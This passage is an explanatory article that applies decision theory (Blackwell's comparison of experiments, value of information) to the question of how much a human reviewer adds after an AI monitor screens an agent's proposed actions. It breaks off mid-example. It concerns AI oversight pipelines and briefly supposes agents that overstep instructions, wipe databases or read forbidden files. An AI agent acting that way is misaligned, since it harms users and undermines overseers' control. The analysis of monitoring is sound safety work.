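# Blackwell informativeness and the value of human review after an AI monitor

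## What does it mean for a human reviewer to add value after an AI monitor?

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that takes actions on its own, such as editing files, running commands and sending messages. Some of these actions do damage, so organisations that run agents check proposed actions before the agent carries them out. In one common arrangement, a second AI system, called an AI monitor, inspects the proposed action and returns a verdict or a suspicion score. A human reviewer then inspects the same action and approves or rejects it. Under a sign-off rule, the action goes ahead only after the reviewer approves it.

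Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, treats each check as a source of information and values the second check by how much it improves the final choice. David Blackwell proved in 1951 the conditions under which one source of information is at least as useful as another for every decision, and Ronald Howard showed in 1966 how to calculate the value of information for a particular decision.

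Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally required a person by default to approve commands and file changes one by one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a substitute in which a language model reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, then allows or blocks each risky command. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops and asks the person. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several subscription plans in August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A user who follows that advice with auto mode on has a two-step pipeline of AI and human review.

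### Why accuracy does not settle it

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 200 are dangerous and 9,800 are harmless. The *state* is the unknown fact that matters for the decision, here whether an action is dangerous or harmless. The *prior* is the probability of a state before anyone has looked, so the prior for danger is 2%. A *signal* is an observation whose probabilities depend on the state, such as a flag from the monitor.

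Two rates describe a yes-or-no signal. The *catch rate* is the share of dangerous actions that a monitor or reviewer flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless actions flagged. Suppose the monitor has a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. It then flags 160 of the 200 dangerous actions and 490 of the 9,800 harmless ones. Suppose the reviewer is more suspicious, with a catch rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. The reviewer then flags 180 dangerous actions and 980 harmless ones.

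The monitor makes 530 mistakes and is 94.7% accurate, while the reviewer makes 1,000 and is 90% accurate. A colleague who approved everything unread would make only 200 mistakes and be 98% accurate, the highest of the three. This is because accuracy counts a missed danger and a false alarm as the same error, so when danger is rare, the harmless cases largely determine the score.

Approval rates have a similar weakness, because they mean little unless compared with the share of actions that are dangerous. Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts by Anthropic's earlier count and 97% by its later one. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many people approve by reflex. That may be true, but even a flawless reviewer would approve 98% of the actions in the example.

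Accuracy also measures each judge separately. A reviewer who repeated the monitor's verdict on every item would match its 94.7% accuracy without changing any outcome.

### Stakes and probabilities

The next step is to specify how bad each error is. Decision theorists call the available choices *actions*, and the pipeline has two: allow or block what the agent proposes. A *payoff* is the number assigned to each combination of action and state. In the example, blocking a harmless proposal has a payoff of −1, allowing a dangerous one has a payoff of −40, and both correct choices have a payoff of 0. The *cost ratio* is the loss from allowing one dangerous proposal divided by the loss from blocking one harmless proposal, which is 40 here.

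The cost ratio determines how probable danger must be to justify a block. If the probability of danger is p, the expected loss is 40p from allowing and 1 − p from blocking, so blocking is better when p exceeds 1/41, or about 2.4%. The same reasoning applies to an umbrella example in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025), where the loss is 100 for getting wet and 50 for carrying the umbrella needlessly. The cost ratio is 2, so the umbrella is worth taking when the chance of rain exceeds one third.

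A flag from the monitor moves the probability of danger from the prior to the *posterior*, the probability after the observation. Bayes's rule gives the size of the move:

- The chance that an action is dangerous and draws a flag is 0.02 × 0.80 = 0.016.
- The chance that an action is harmless and draws a flag is 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.049.
- The total chance of a flag is 0.016 + 0.049 = 0.065.
- The posterior is 0.016 / 0.065, or 24.6%.

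Of the 650 flagged actions, 160 are dangerous, which gives the same posterior of 24.6%. About three in four flags are therefore false alarms, but the pipeline should still block flagged actions because 24.6% is about ten times the 2.4% threshold. Of the 9,350 unflagged actions, 40 are dangerous. That is a posterior of 0.43%, which is below the threshold, so the pipeline should allow unflagged actions.

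The prior probability that an action is dangerous matters as much as the monitor's quality. In Anthropic's tests, the full automatic check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. At those rates, a block is correct about 68% of the time if one action in a hundred is dangerous, and about 17% of the time if one in a thousand is.

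### The value of a signal

The value of a signal is the best expected payoff with it minus the best expected payoff without it. Without a signal, the pipeline must treat every action alike. Blocking everything loses 9,800 units and allowing everything loses 200 × 40 = 8,000, so its smallest possible loss is 8,000. With the monitor, the pipeline blocks flagged actions and loses 490 on false alarms plus 40 × 40 = 1,600 on missed dangers, for a total of 2,090. The monitor is therefore worth 8,000 − 2,090 = 5,910 units per 10,000 actions.

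The reviewer working alone would lose 980 + 20 × 40 = 1,780 and so has a value of 6,220. This is more than the monitor's value, even though the reviewer is less accurate. The colleague who approves everything has a value of zero.

Howard set out this subtraction in *Information Value Theory*, which Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. He was arguing against attempts to use Claude Shannon's theory of communication to measure how much uncertainty matters to a decision maker, because the theory considers only probabilities. In his example, a firm bidding for a contract knows neither its own costs, which lie between 0 and 1, nor the lowest rival bid, which lies between 0 and 2. Its best bid yields an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its own costs before bidding would raise that to 28/96, and learning the rival bid would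 raise it to 54/96. Knowing the rival bid is therefore worth 27 times as much as knowing its own costs, though the bid's range is only twice as wide, because the firm can use it to control whether it wins.

For an ideal user the value of a signal is never negative. The short reason is that such a user may ignore it, and so always has the old payoff to fall back on. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, lays out the proof that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967, and traces the idea back through Hosiasson's paper of 1931 to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey. Write f(j, k) for the probability of observation k times the expected payoff of choice j given k. Someone who looks first can pick the best j separately for each k. Someone who does not look must pick a single j for all of them. And a sum of separate maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the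 sums:

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

In the example, over 10,000 actions, blocking the flagged group gives a loss of 490 and allowing it gives 6,400. Blocking the unflagged group gives a loss of 9,310 and allowing it gives 1,600. Choosing the option with the lower loss in each group gives a total of 490 + 1,600 = 2,090, while applying a single choice to both groups gives at least 8,000. Using the signal gives the same total as ignoring it only if one choice is best whatever the signal is.

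The theorem assumes an ideal user, and Skyrms spells out the conditions in *The Value of Knowledge*. The observation must be free and must not disturb what is observed. His counterexample is an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, charged with keeping a match dry, lights it to make sure that it is dry. The user must also update by Bayes's rule, then take the best available choice, and be certain beforehand of doing both. The theorem does not protect a "compulsive loser" who updates correctly and then picks the worst option.

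### Added value

The *added value* of the reviewer is the best expected payoff from using the monitor's and reviewer's signals together, minus the best expected payoff from using the monitor's signal alone. This is the formula for the value of a signal, applied when the user already has the monitor's verdict, so it is also never negative for an ideal user. Guo and colleagues apply this subtraction to any pairing of human and machine judgements. They note that the difference can be small either because the new signal has little to do with the state or because the first judge already uses the information in that signal.

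Suppose the reviewer judges each action without seeing the monitor's verdict. Suppose also that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the monitor's, both among dangerous actions and among harmless ones. The 10,000 actions then fall into four groups.

| Monitor | Reviewer | Dangerous | Harmless | Probability of danger | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| flags | rejects | 144 | 49 | 74.6% | block |
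| flags | approves | 16 | 441 | 3.5% | block |
| does not flag | rejects | 36 | 931 | 3.7% | block |
| does not flag | approves | 4 | 8,379 | 0.05% | allow |

The reviewer changes the outcome only for the 967 actions that the monitor passes and the reviewer rejects. Blocking them stops 36 harmful actions, which prevents 36 × 40 = 1,440 units of harm, but also blocks 931 harmless actions, at a loss of 1 unit each. The reviewer therefore adds 1,440 − 931 = 509 units of value.

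The added value is far below the 6,220 the reviewer would be worth alone, because the monitor has already caught 144 of the 180 dangerous actions that the reviewer would reject. If the loss from reviewing one action is more than about a twentieth of the loss from a needless block, reviewing all 10,000 actions loses more than it gains. If the reviewer's verdicts merely copied the monitor's, the two middle groups would be empty and the added value would be zero.

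A signal can also be worth more when added to another than it is alone. For Howard's bidding firm, knowing its own costs is worth 1/96 alone but 2/96 once it knows the rival bid. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme medical example. A disease affects 0.1% of patients. A doctor and an AI each catch 70% of cases with a 1% false-alarm rate, and their errors are independent given the patient's condition. One positive finding raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, which may be too low to justify treatment, so either judge alone can be worth almost nothing. Two positive findings raise it to 83.1%, a benefit that testing each judge separately would not reveal.

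### Informing and deciding

So far the reviewer has only supplied information, which an ideal rule combines with the monitor's verdict. A person can also make the final decision. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) separates these roles. In its test on up to 3,408 submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, AI models assessed ten aspects of each paper, and a rule selected the aspects on which human judgement would help most. Predictions that used human assessments of three aspects matched the benchmark that used all ten. People supplied information about particular aspects in this test, and the proposal still allows a person to make the final decision.

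In the running example, the difference between the two jobs affects the total loss. If the reviewer's verdict simply overrides the monitor's, the pipeline loses 1,780 units. That is 310 less than with the monitor alone, but a reduction of 509 was possible. The missing 199 comes from the 457 actions that the monitor flags and the reviewer approves. Releasing them spares 441 harmless actions, which saves one unit each, but lets through 16 dangerous ones, which add 640 units of loss. A sign-off rule that lets the reviewer add rejections but not lift the monitor's blocks would achieve the full reduction of 509.

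Amin and colleagues prove a general version of this accounting for squared error and a related family of losses. In their setting, the AI advises a person, and the gain in practice equals the value the advice adds minus a penalty for how the person uses it. The penalty can exceed the added value. A pipeline can ignore a reviewer who only provides information, but it can't ignore one who makes the final decision, so a poor enough decision-maker can make it perform worse than the monitor alone.

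Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, argue that audits of human review tend to measure what the person knows when they ought to measure whether that knowledge would alter the action. They also separate the value that review could have from the value a working system obtains. Arguments about human review run together four questions that can have different answers for the same reviewer:

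1. Is the human reviewer more informative than the AI monitor?
2. Does the reviewer know anything that the monitor's output does not already convey?
3. Would that knowledge change the choice between allowing and blocking?
4. Does the pipeline use it well?

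## When is one signal more informative than another, and when can they not be ranked?

At a cost ratio of 40, the reviewer with a 90% catch rate was worth more than the monitor with an 80% catch rate. At a cost ratio of 10, the order reverses, because using the monitor would lose 890 units per 10,000 actions and using the reviewer would lose 1,180. Knowing which signal is worth more for one decision therefore doesn't settle which is more informative in general. Blackwell, who called a signal an "experiment", studied a stricter comparison, in which one signal must be at least as useful as the other for every decision.

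Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, took the definition from unpublished work by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. He showed that a signal is at least as useful as any noisy copy of itself. For two states, he also proved the converse, that a signal that is never more useful than another is equivalent to a noisy copy of it. Sherman and Stein later proved the converse for more than two states when signals have finitely many outcomes. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof that also covers signals with infinitely many outcomes.

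### Three equivalent conditions

Write a signal as a matrix with one row for each state and one column for each outcome. Each entry is the probability of that outcome in that state, so every row sums to 1. For two signals P and Q about the same states, Blackwell's theorem makes three conditions equivalent:

1. For every prior, every set of actions and every table of payoffs, the best expected payoff with P is at least as high as with Q.
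2. There is a matrix M, with no negative entries and with rows that sum to 1, such that Q = PM.
3. The posteriors after P are more spread out than those after Q. Precisely, the average of φ(posterior) is at least as high under P for every continuous convex function φ, meaning one whose graph never bends downward.

If the conditions hold, P *Blackwell-dominates* Q. If neither signal dominates the other, they are *incomparable*.

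The second condition defines a *garbling*. The entry of M in row j and column k is the probability of reporting outcome k after seeing outcome j of P. These probabilities don't depend on the state, so anyone who has P can produce a signal with Q's error rates by adding noise to P.

QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* has a small example with three outcomes, which could be a monitor's scores:

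| State | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Harmless | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Suppose the software shows only a flag instead of the score. It raises the flag for every high score and, at random, for half of the medium ones. The flag has a catch rate of 0.6 + 0.15 = 75% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 + 0.15 = 25%. It is a garbling of the score, and the rows of M for high, medium and low scores are (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1).

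The posteriors move closer together as a result. If half of all actions are dangerous, the probability of danger is 6/7 after a high score, 1/2 after a medium one and 1/7 after a low one. It is 3/4 after a flag and 1/4 without one. The 3/4 is the average of 6/7 and 1/2, weighted by the 70% of flags that come from high scores and the 30% that come from medium ones (0.7 × 6/7 + 0.3 × 1/2 = 3/4). Garbling always averages posteriors like this, and no later processing of the flag can restore the 6/7.

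The third condition must hold for *every* convex function. Reduction in Shannon entropy corresponds to just one such function, so a signal can reduce entropy more than another and still fail to dominate it. Liang (2022) points out in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* that variance ranks all signals in a single order, so it can't be equivalent to an order that leaves some pairs unranked. The same is true of any other single score.

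The prior hardly matters to the ranking, as Bertschinger and Rauh (2014) show in *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice*. Doubling the probability of a state has the same effect on a decision as doubling the payoffs in that state, up to an overall scale. If a ranking holds at one prior that gives every state some chance, it therefore holds at all priors, because the first condition already covers all payoffs.

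The theorem compares P and Q as separate signals. It doesn't account for whether they tend to be wrong about the same items, which greatly affects how useful they are together.

### Why the theorem holds

The easy direction is that a garbling is never more useful than the original. Suppose Q = PM, and take any rule for acting on Q. A person who sees outcome j of P can draw an outcome k at random, using the probabilities in row j of M, and then do whatever the rule prescribes for k. In state i, the probability of drawing k is

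Σⱼ P(i, j) M(j, k) = Q(i, k),

which is exactly the probability that someone with Q would see k. The imitator therefore takes each action with the same probability in each state as the person with Q, and gets the same expected payoff for any prior and any payoffs. The best rule for P does at least as well as this imitation, which completes the proof.

The second condition implies the third because each posterior under a garbling is an average of posteriors under the original signal, and the average of a convex function is at least its value at the average. The third implies the first because each action's expected payoff is a linear function of the posterior, and the best available payoff is the maximum of these functions, which makes it convex.

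The hard direction to prove is that if P is at least as useful as Q in every decision problem, then Q is a garbling of P. It is hard because P's usefulness gives a way to match Q in each problem separately, whereas a garbling is one recipe that works in all of them. Liang gives a proof, due to de Oliveira, which assumes that Q is not a garbling of P and then finds a decision problem in which Q is strictly better.

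Let the available actions be announcements of Q's outcomes. Someone who has Q can announce what they see, and the resulting table of probabilities, state by state, is Q itself. Someone who has P can produce only tables of the form PM, and by assumption Q is not one of them. These tables form a closed, bounded and convex set, since mixing two ways of announcing gives a third. A point outside such a set can always be separated from it by a flat surface. In numbers, there is a v(i, k) for each state i and announcement k such that

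Σ v(i, k) Q(i, k) > Σ v(i, k) (PM)(i, k) for every M.

If v(i, k) is the payoff for announcing k in state i and all states are equally likely, each side of the inequality is the expected payoff multiplied by the number of states. The person with Q therefore does strictly better.

Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, reaches the same result using a game. One player chooses the losses attached to Q's outcomes, and the other chooses M to minimize the loss with PM minus the loss with Q. If the second player can keep this difference at or below zero for every choice of losses, then in equilibrium a single M does so for all of them. That M must satisfy PM = Q, because the first player could exploit any entry where PM was larger than Q.

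### The test for two states

When an action is either dangerous or harmless, the comparison fits on a graph with the false-alarm rate f on the horizontal axis and the catch rate d on the vertical one. A yes/no signal is a single point (f, d), but its user can do more than follow it. Blocking a share a of flagged actions and a share b of unflagged ones gives

catch rate = ad + b(1 − d), false-alarm rate = af + b(1 − f).

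As a and b range from 0 to 1, the results fill a parallelogram. Its corners are (0, 0) for never blocking, (f, d) for following the signal, (1, 1) for always blocking, and (1 − f, 1 − d) for doing the opposite of the signal. The points in the parallelogram are exactly the yes/no garblings of the signal. A yes/no signal therefore dominates exactly the yes/no signals in its parallelogram.

Bertschinger and Rauh describe the corresponding shape, called a zonotope, for signals with more outcomes. With two states, P dominates Q exactly when P's zonotope contains Q's. For a monitor that returns a suspicion score, the upper edge of the zonotope is the ROC curve, which plots the catch rate against the false-alarm rate as the flagging threshold varies, with any dips replaced by straight lines. *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (2026) proves the same equivalence using these curves, showing that one signal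 dominates another exactly when its curve is nowhere lower.

Now suppose that 1% of actions are dangerous. The monitor flags 90% of dangerous actions and 10% of safe ones. The reviewer is more lenient, flagging 50% of dangerous actions and 1% of safe ones.

| | Monitor | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 90% | 50% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 1% |
| Probability of danger after a flag or rejection | 8.3% | 33.6% |
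| Probability of danger after a pass or approval | 0.11% | 0.51% |

The monitor and the reviewer cannot be ranked. Blackwell's test for yes/no signals uses only the last two rows. To be more informative, a signal must have both the higher posterior probability of danger after a rejection and the lower one after a pass. Here the reviewer's rejection is stronger evidence of danger, but the monitor's pass is stronger evidence of safety.

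The graph gives the same answer. A user would have to ignore nine in ten of the monitor's flags to lower its false alarm rate to the reviewer's 1%, which would reduce its catch rate to 9%. A user could raise the reviewer's catch rate by also blocking some approved actions at random, but the catch rate would be only 54.5% when the false alarm rate reached the monitor's 10%.

Another way to compare the signals is to try to solve Q = PM directly. Imitating the reviewer with the monitor's verdicts means rejecting a share a of flagged actions and a share b of unflagged ones, where 0.9a + 0.1b = 0.50 and 0.1a + 0.9b = 0.01. The only solution is a = 56.1% and b = −5.1%, which is impossible because a share cannot be negative. *Blackwell Boundaries* (Liu, 2026) proves a version of this check for any number of states, provided that the first signal has as many outcomes as there are states and that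 no outcome is equivalent to a blend of the others. Only one M can then solve the equation, so it is enough to check whether any of its entries are negative.

Only the reviewer's low false-alarm rate keeps the monitor from dominating the reviewer. If that rate were 6% and the catch rate were the same, the solution would be a = 55.5% and b = 0.5%. Software could then reproduce the reviewer's error rates by randomly rejecting 55.5% of the actions the monitor flags and 0.5% of those it doesn't. The boundary is 5.6%, the reviewer's 50% catch rate divided by 9, the ratio of the monitor's catch rate to its false-alarm rate.

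### Where each signal is better

Since the two signals are incomparable, each must be better for some decisions. Suppose a needless block counts as a loss of 1 and allowing a bad action counts as a loss of c. The expected loss per action is then 0.01 × 0.10 × c + 0.99 × 0.10 = 0.001c + 0.099 for someone who follows the monitor, and 0.005c + 0.0099 for someone who follows the reviewer. Someone who ignores both signals has an expected loss of 0.01c if they allow every action, or 0.99 if they block every action.

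At a cost ratio of 10, the reviewer alone gives a loss of 0.060. Following the monitor alone would give 0.109, which is worse than the 0.100 from allowing everything, so it is better to ignore the monitor when it is the only signal. At a cost ratio of 100, the loss is 0.199 with the monitor alone and 0.510 with the reviewer alone. The two losses are equal at a cost ratio of about 22.3.

| Cost ratio | Monitor alone | Reviewer alone |
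|---|---|---|
| below 2 | no value | no value |
| 2 to 11 | no value | some value |
| 11 to 22 | some value | more value |
| 22 to 196 | more value | some value |
| 196 to 891 | some value | no value |
| above 891 | no value | no value |

At the two extremes, no verdict from either of them could justify a departure from allowing everything or from blocking everything.

Common summary scores do not show this reversal. The reviewer is more accurate (98.5% versus 90%), but the monitor has the larger area under the ROC curve (0.90 versus 0.745), a popular measure of how well a test separates two groups. Each ranking is correct for some cost ratios and wrong for others. Ratigan and Cowen (2024) argue more generally in *The VOROS* that a classifier with the larger area can have a much higher total cost when one class is much rarer or one error much more harmful.

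With two states, checking every cost ratio is enough to establish dominance, as QuantEcon explains in terms of posteriors. Any convex function of a single probability p can be approximated to any accuracy by a sum of a straight line and functions of the form max(p − t, 0), each of which is flat up to a threshold t and rises after it. The straight line has the same average under both signals, because their average posteriors are equal. Each threshold t corresponds to a cost ratio c, with t = 1/(1 + c), and the expected saving from a signal, relative to allowing everything, is (1 + c) times the average of max(p − t, 0). Problems with many possible responses, such as allowing, delaying, sandboxing or blocking, therefore require no further test.

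### More than two kinds of action

"Dangerous" often covers several things. Suppose an action can be harmless, destructive or unauthorised. A destructive command might wipe a database that the agent had permission to edit, and an unauthorised one might read a file that the user had put off limits. Suppose also that the monitor recognises only destructive commands and the human reviewer recognises only unauthorised ones.

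A monitor that detects only destructive commands and a reviewer who detects only unauthorised ones cannot be ranked, however accurate each is. The monitor's verdicts have the same probabilities for an unauthorised command as for a harmless one. Garbling those verdicts, which means adding noise without looking at the command again, keeps the probabilities equal, so it cannot match a reviewer who tells the two cases apart even slightly better than chance. Likewise, garbling the reviewer's verdicts cannot match the monitor's, because the reviewer does not distinguish destructive commands from harmless ones. With only two states, a sufficiently accurate monitor dominates any fallible reviewer, but with these three, even a perfect detector of destructive commands does not dominate a poor detector of unauthorised ones.

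Merging the two failures into a single "dangerous" state can produce a ranking, but that ranking depends on how common each failure is. Suppose each specialist catches every failure in its own area and none in the other, and never raises a false alarm. If 70% of dangerous actions are destructive, the monitor catches 70% of dangerous actions and the person 30%, so the monitor dominates in the two-state test. If only 30% are destructive, the person dominates, though neither specialist has changed. The merged comparison also assumes that the two failures are equally harmful.

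*Complementary Information Sources* (Wang, 2026) uses a similar three-state example, in which one source reveals only whether the first state holds and another reveals only whether the third does. The benchmark is a coin flip that picks one of the two sources and discloses which. Each source alone is worse than the coin flip for some decision, because the decision may depend on the state that the other source reveals. But someone who chooses a source after learning the decision never does worse than the coin flip. Wang proves more generally that choosing in this way matches or beats a benchmark in every decision problem exactly when some lottery of this kind over the sources Blackwell-dominates the benchmark.

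Incomparability also turns up where one signal looks plainly better. Liu gives a pair of yes/no signals about three equally likely states, one good and two faulty:

| State | First signal: chance of "yes" | Second signal: chance of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Fault A | 4/5 | 3/5 |
| Fault B | 1/5 | 4/15 |

By the two-state test, the first signal dominates the second on any two of the three states, but it does not dominate over all three. In Liu's decision problem, continuing yields 2 if the state is good, auditing yields 1 if there is a fault, and any other combination yields nothing. The second signal gives an expected payoff of 32/45, or about 0.71. The first gives 2/3, the same as either choice would yield without any information, because a "yes" from it makes fault A more likely and fault B less likely by equal amounts. This helps to identify the fault but leaves the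 probability of there being one at two thirds.

In another of Liu's examples, a signal reports which fault is present. The stronger version identifies fault 1 correctly with probability 0.4 and fault 2 with probability 0.8. Otherwise it gives a random report, naming each fault 45% of the time and "no fault" 10% of the time. The weaker version has the same random component, but its probabilities are only 0.39 and 0.1. It is worse on both faults, yet it is not a garbling of the stronger version. Noise would have to relabel about half of the stronger version's reports of fault 2 to weaken them that much. But the weaker version also names fault 2 in 45% of its random reports, so other reports would have to replace the relabelled ones. There are too few "no fault" reports to do this, and almost all reports of fault 1 must stay unchanged to keep the 0.39.

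Blackwell noticed that adding a third state makes rankings fragile. A yes/no signal whose chances of a "yes" in the three states are 0, 1/2 and 1 dominates another yes/no signal only if the other's middle chance is exactly halfway between its outer two. For instance, it dominates a signal with chances of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, but not one with 0.2, 0.51 and 0.8. With two states, small changes in the error rates rarely change the ranking unless one signal is on the edge of the other's parallelogram.

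Bertschinger and Rauh prove that, for any number of states, one signal's zonotope contains another's exactly when the first signal is at least as good in every problem with two actions. With three or more states, this requirement is weaker than Blackwell's, so a pipeline that can only allow or block can rank some pairs of signals that Blackwell's order can't. *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems* (2025) describes their example, which has three states. One signal reveals the state half the time and otherwise reveals nothing. The other always rules out one of the two wrong states. The first is at least as good for every two-way choice. The second is better for someone who has three options and needs only to avoid the one that matches the state, because it always identifies a safe option. A pipeline that could never face such a three-way choice can disregard this example. The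 case of the specialists still applies to it, because whether to block destructive commands and whether to block unauthorised ones are both two-way choices.

### Lehmann's narrower class of problems

The statistician Erich Lehmann argued in 1988 that Blackwell's order demands too much, because it ranks one signal above another only if the first is at least as useful in every decision problem, including those that nobody faces. An exercise in Liang's notes, scaled up to whole numbers, shows how odd the results can be. Suppose an action's severity is 0, 1, 2 or 3, each equally likely. Score A equals the severity plus an error that is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. Score B is the same except that its error ranges from −1.5 to 1.5. Score A looks better by any ordinary standard, yet it does not dominate Score B, as it would if only two levels of severity were possible.

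With four severity levels, the more precise score, A, is not better for every task. Suppose the task is to guess whether the severity is even or odd. Score A identifies the exact level a quarter of the time and otherwise narrows it to two neighbouring levels, one even and one odd, so the best guess is right 62.5% of the time. Score B often narrows it to three consecutive levels, such as 0, 1 and 2. Two of those are even, so guessing "even" is right two times in three. Overall, guesses based on score B are right 66.7% of the time. However, whether the severity is even or odd has no bearing on whether to block an action.

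Lehmann restricted the comparison to *monotone* problems, in which the states and the actions each have a natural order and higher actions become more valuable in higher states. Choosing how strictly to respond to a given severity is monotone, unlike guessing whether a number is even or odd. The signals must also have the monotone likelihood ratio property, which means that a higher score is always relatively more likely in a higher state.

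Cheng and Kim (2024), in *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures*, describe both orders in terms of garbling. Blackwell's order requires the noise to be the same in every state, while Lehmann's lets it depend on the state, provided that it tends to push scores higher in lower states than in higher ones. Such noise can only weaken the link between high scores and high states. In the severity example, stretching score A's error by half turns score A into score B. This requires knowing the true severity, so it is not a garbling in Blackwell's sense. But for any given reading of score A, the stretched score is higher when the true severity is lower, so the stretching meets Lehmann's condition. Score A is therefore at least as good as score B in every monotone problem.

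Lehmann's order can rank more signals than Blackwell's only when there are three or more ordered states. Cheng and Kim note that the two orders coincide for orderly signals about two states, so the monitor and reviewer with catch rates of 90% and 50% remain incomparable. Lehmann's order also doesn't rank the two specialists. If "harmless" comes first in the order of states, one specialist flags the middle state and passes those on either side, which violates the likelihood condition. If "harmless" goes in the middle, blocking is right at both ends, so the problem is not monotone.

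Wang finds a further limit in a four-state example. In every monotone problem, at least one of two sources outperforms a benchmark, but no fixed lottery over the two outperforms it in all such problems. Wang's guarantee for Blackwell's order extends to monotone problems only if the user must pick one source to serve several of them at once.

### A restricted range of cost ratios

With two states, relaxing Blackwell's requirement means ruling out some ratios of the harm from a missed danger to the harm from a needless block. An organisation may not know the exact ratio but may be confident that it is between 30 and 150. If 1% of actions are dangerous, the monitor is then better than the reviewer throughout that range. If the range were 5 to 20, the reviewer would be better throughout. To choose between them, the organisation only needs agreement on whether the ratio is above or below 22.

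Ratigan and Cowen explain that points with the same expected cost lie on a straight line on the graph of catch rate against false-alarm rate. The line's slope is the number of harmless actions for each dangerous one, divided by the cost ratio. Two signals have the same expected cost when the line through their points has that slope. Here the slope between the points is (0.90 − 0.50) / (0.10 − 0.01) = 4.44, and there are 99 harmless actions for each dangerous one, so the signals have the same expected cost when the cost ratio is 99 / 4.44 = 22.3.

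The formula also depends on how often actions are dangerous, so an organisation needs a range for that as well as for the harm. If only 0.1% of actions are dangerous, the crossing moves to a cost ratio of about 225. An organisation that puts the cost ratio between 50 and 200, and the share of dangerous actions between 0.5% and 2%, can still conclude that the monitor is better. If the share might be as low as 0.1%, it can't, because the reviewer would then be better across the whole range of cost ratios.

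Ratigan and Cowen propose a single score for such cases, which averages a classifier's performance over the range of costs and frequencies that the user considers possible. A signal that is better throughout the range gets the higher score. But if the range includes the crossing, the signal with the higher score is still worse for part of the range. For a pipeline whose actions vary widely in what they could damage, it is safer to compare the two losses at both ends of the range and at any points between them where the best use of either signal changes. Each loss changes linearly with the cost ratio between neighboring points, so a signal that is better at two neighboring points is better everywhere between them.

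With several kinds of danger, the organisation needs more than one range, because it must also set bounds on how harmful each kind is relative to the others and on how often each occurs. To compare the two specialists, it must decide how much an unauthorised action matters compared with a destructive one, and measuring either specialist's accuracy cannot settle that.

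## Can a less informative reviewer still add something?

An organisation deciding whether to keep a human reviewer usually already has a monitor and will go on using it. It therefore needs to know how much the reviewer adds to the monitor, not whether the reviewer is more informative than the monitor. Their separate error rates can't show this, because they don't determine how much the two signals convey jointly, as Gentzkow and Kamenica point out in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (2016).

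### The exact condition

Write m for the monitor's output, r for the reviewer's verdict and s for the state. The reviewer adds nothing in any decision problem if and only if

P(r | m, s) = P(r | m)

for every verdict r and every combination of m and s that can occur. In words, among actions that got the same output from the monitor, the reviewer is no more likely to reject a dangerous one than a harmless one. Statisticians say that the verdict is independent of the state given the monitor's output. By Bayes's rule, this is the same as P(s | m, r) = P(s | m), so the verdict leaves the probability of danger where the monitor's output put it.

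If the condition holds, the reviewer adds nothing, because the probabilities given m and r are the same as those given m alone, so the best action is also the same.

Suppose the condition fails. Then after some output m, the reviewer's verdict changes the probability of some state. Let t be that state's probability after m alone. Since t is an average of the probabilities after each verdict, at least one verdict must raise the probability above t and another must lower it below t. Consider a bet that pays 1 − t if the state holds and loses t if it doesn't. Someone who has seen only m expects to gain t(1 − t) − (1 − t)t = 0 by betting, the same as by declining. Someone who has also seen the verdict can bet when the probability is above t and decline otherwise, and so expects a gain. After every other output, seeing the verdict can't reduce an ideal user's expected gain. The reviewer therefore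 adds value in this decision problem.

With two states, the bet is a choice between allowing and blocking at a particular cost ratio. When 1% of actions are dangerous, an action flagged by the monitor with a 90% catch rate and a 10% false-alarm rate has a 1/12 probability of being dangerous. At a cost ratio of 11, blocking flagged actions is therefore exactly as good as allowing them, so any reviewer who can tell dangerous flagged actions from harmless ones even slightly better than chance adds value.

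Whether a less informative reviewer can add something depends on what the monitor reports as well as on what it detects. If the monitor reduces a suspicion score to a flag, a reviewer who can only tell high-scoring cases from medium-scoring ones may add something to the flag, but would add nothing to the score. In that case it would be cheaper to show the score than to pay a reviewer.

### What a ranking implies about added value

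If the reviewer adds nothing in any problem, averaging the condition over the monitor's outputs gives

P(r | s) = Σₘ P(m | s) P(r | m).

This is the equation for a garbling, with P(r | m) as the noise, so a reviewer who never adds anything is a garbling of the monitor. Therefore, if the monitor does not Blackwell-dominate the reviewer, the reviewer must add value in some decision problem, however much their mistakes overlap. The reviewer with a catch rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 1% meets this condition, because the two-state calculation gave a negative share of rejections.

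A reviewer whom the monitor dominates may add something or nothing. *Diversity, Disagreement, and Information Aggregation* (Cheng and Börgers, 2024) studies pairs of experts whose individual error rates stay fixed while the overlap between their mistakes varies. In one example, the two states are equally likely. One expert is right 80% of the time in both states, and the other is right 60% of the time.

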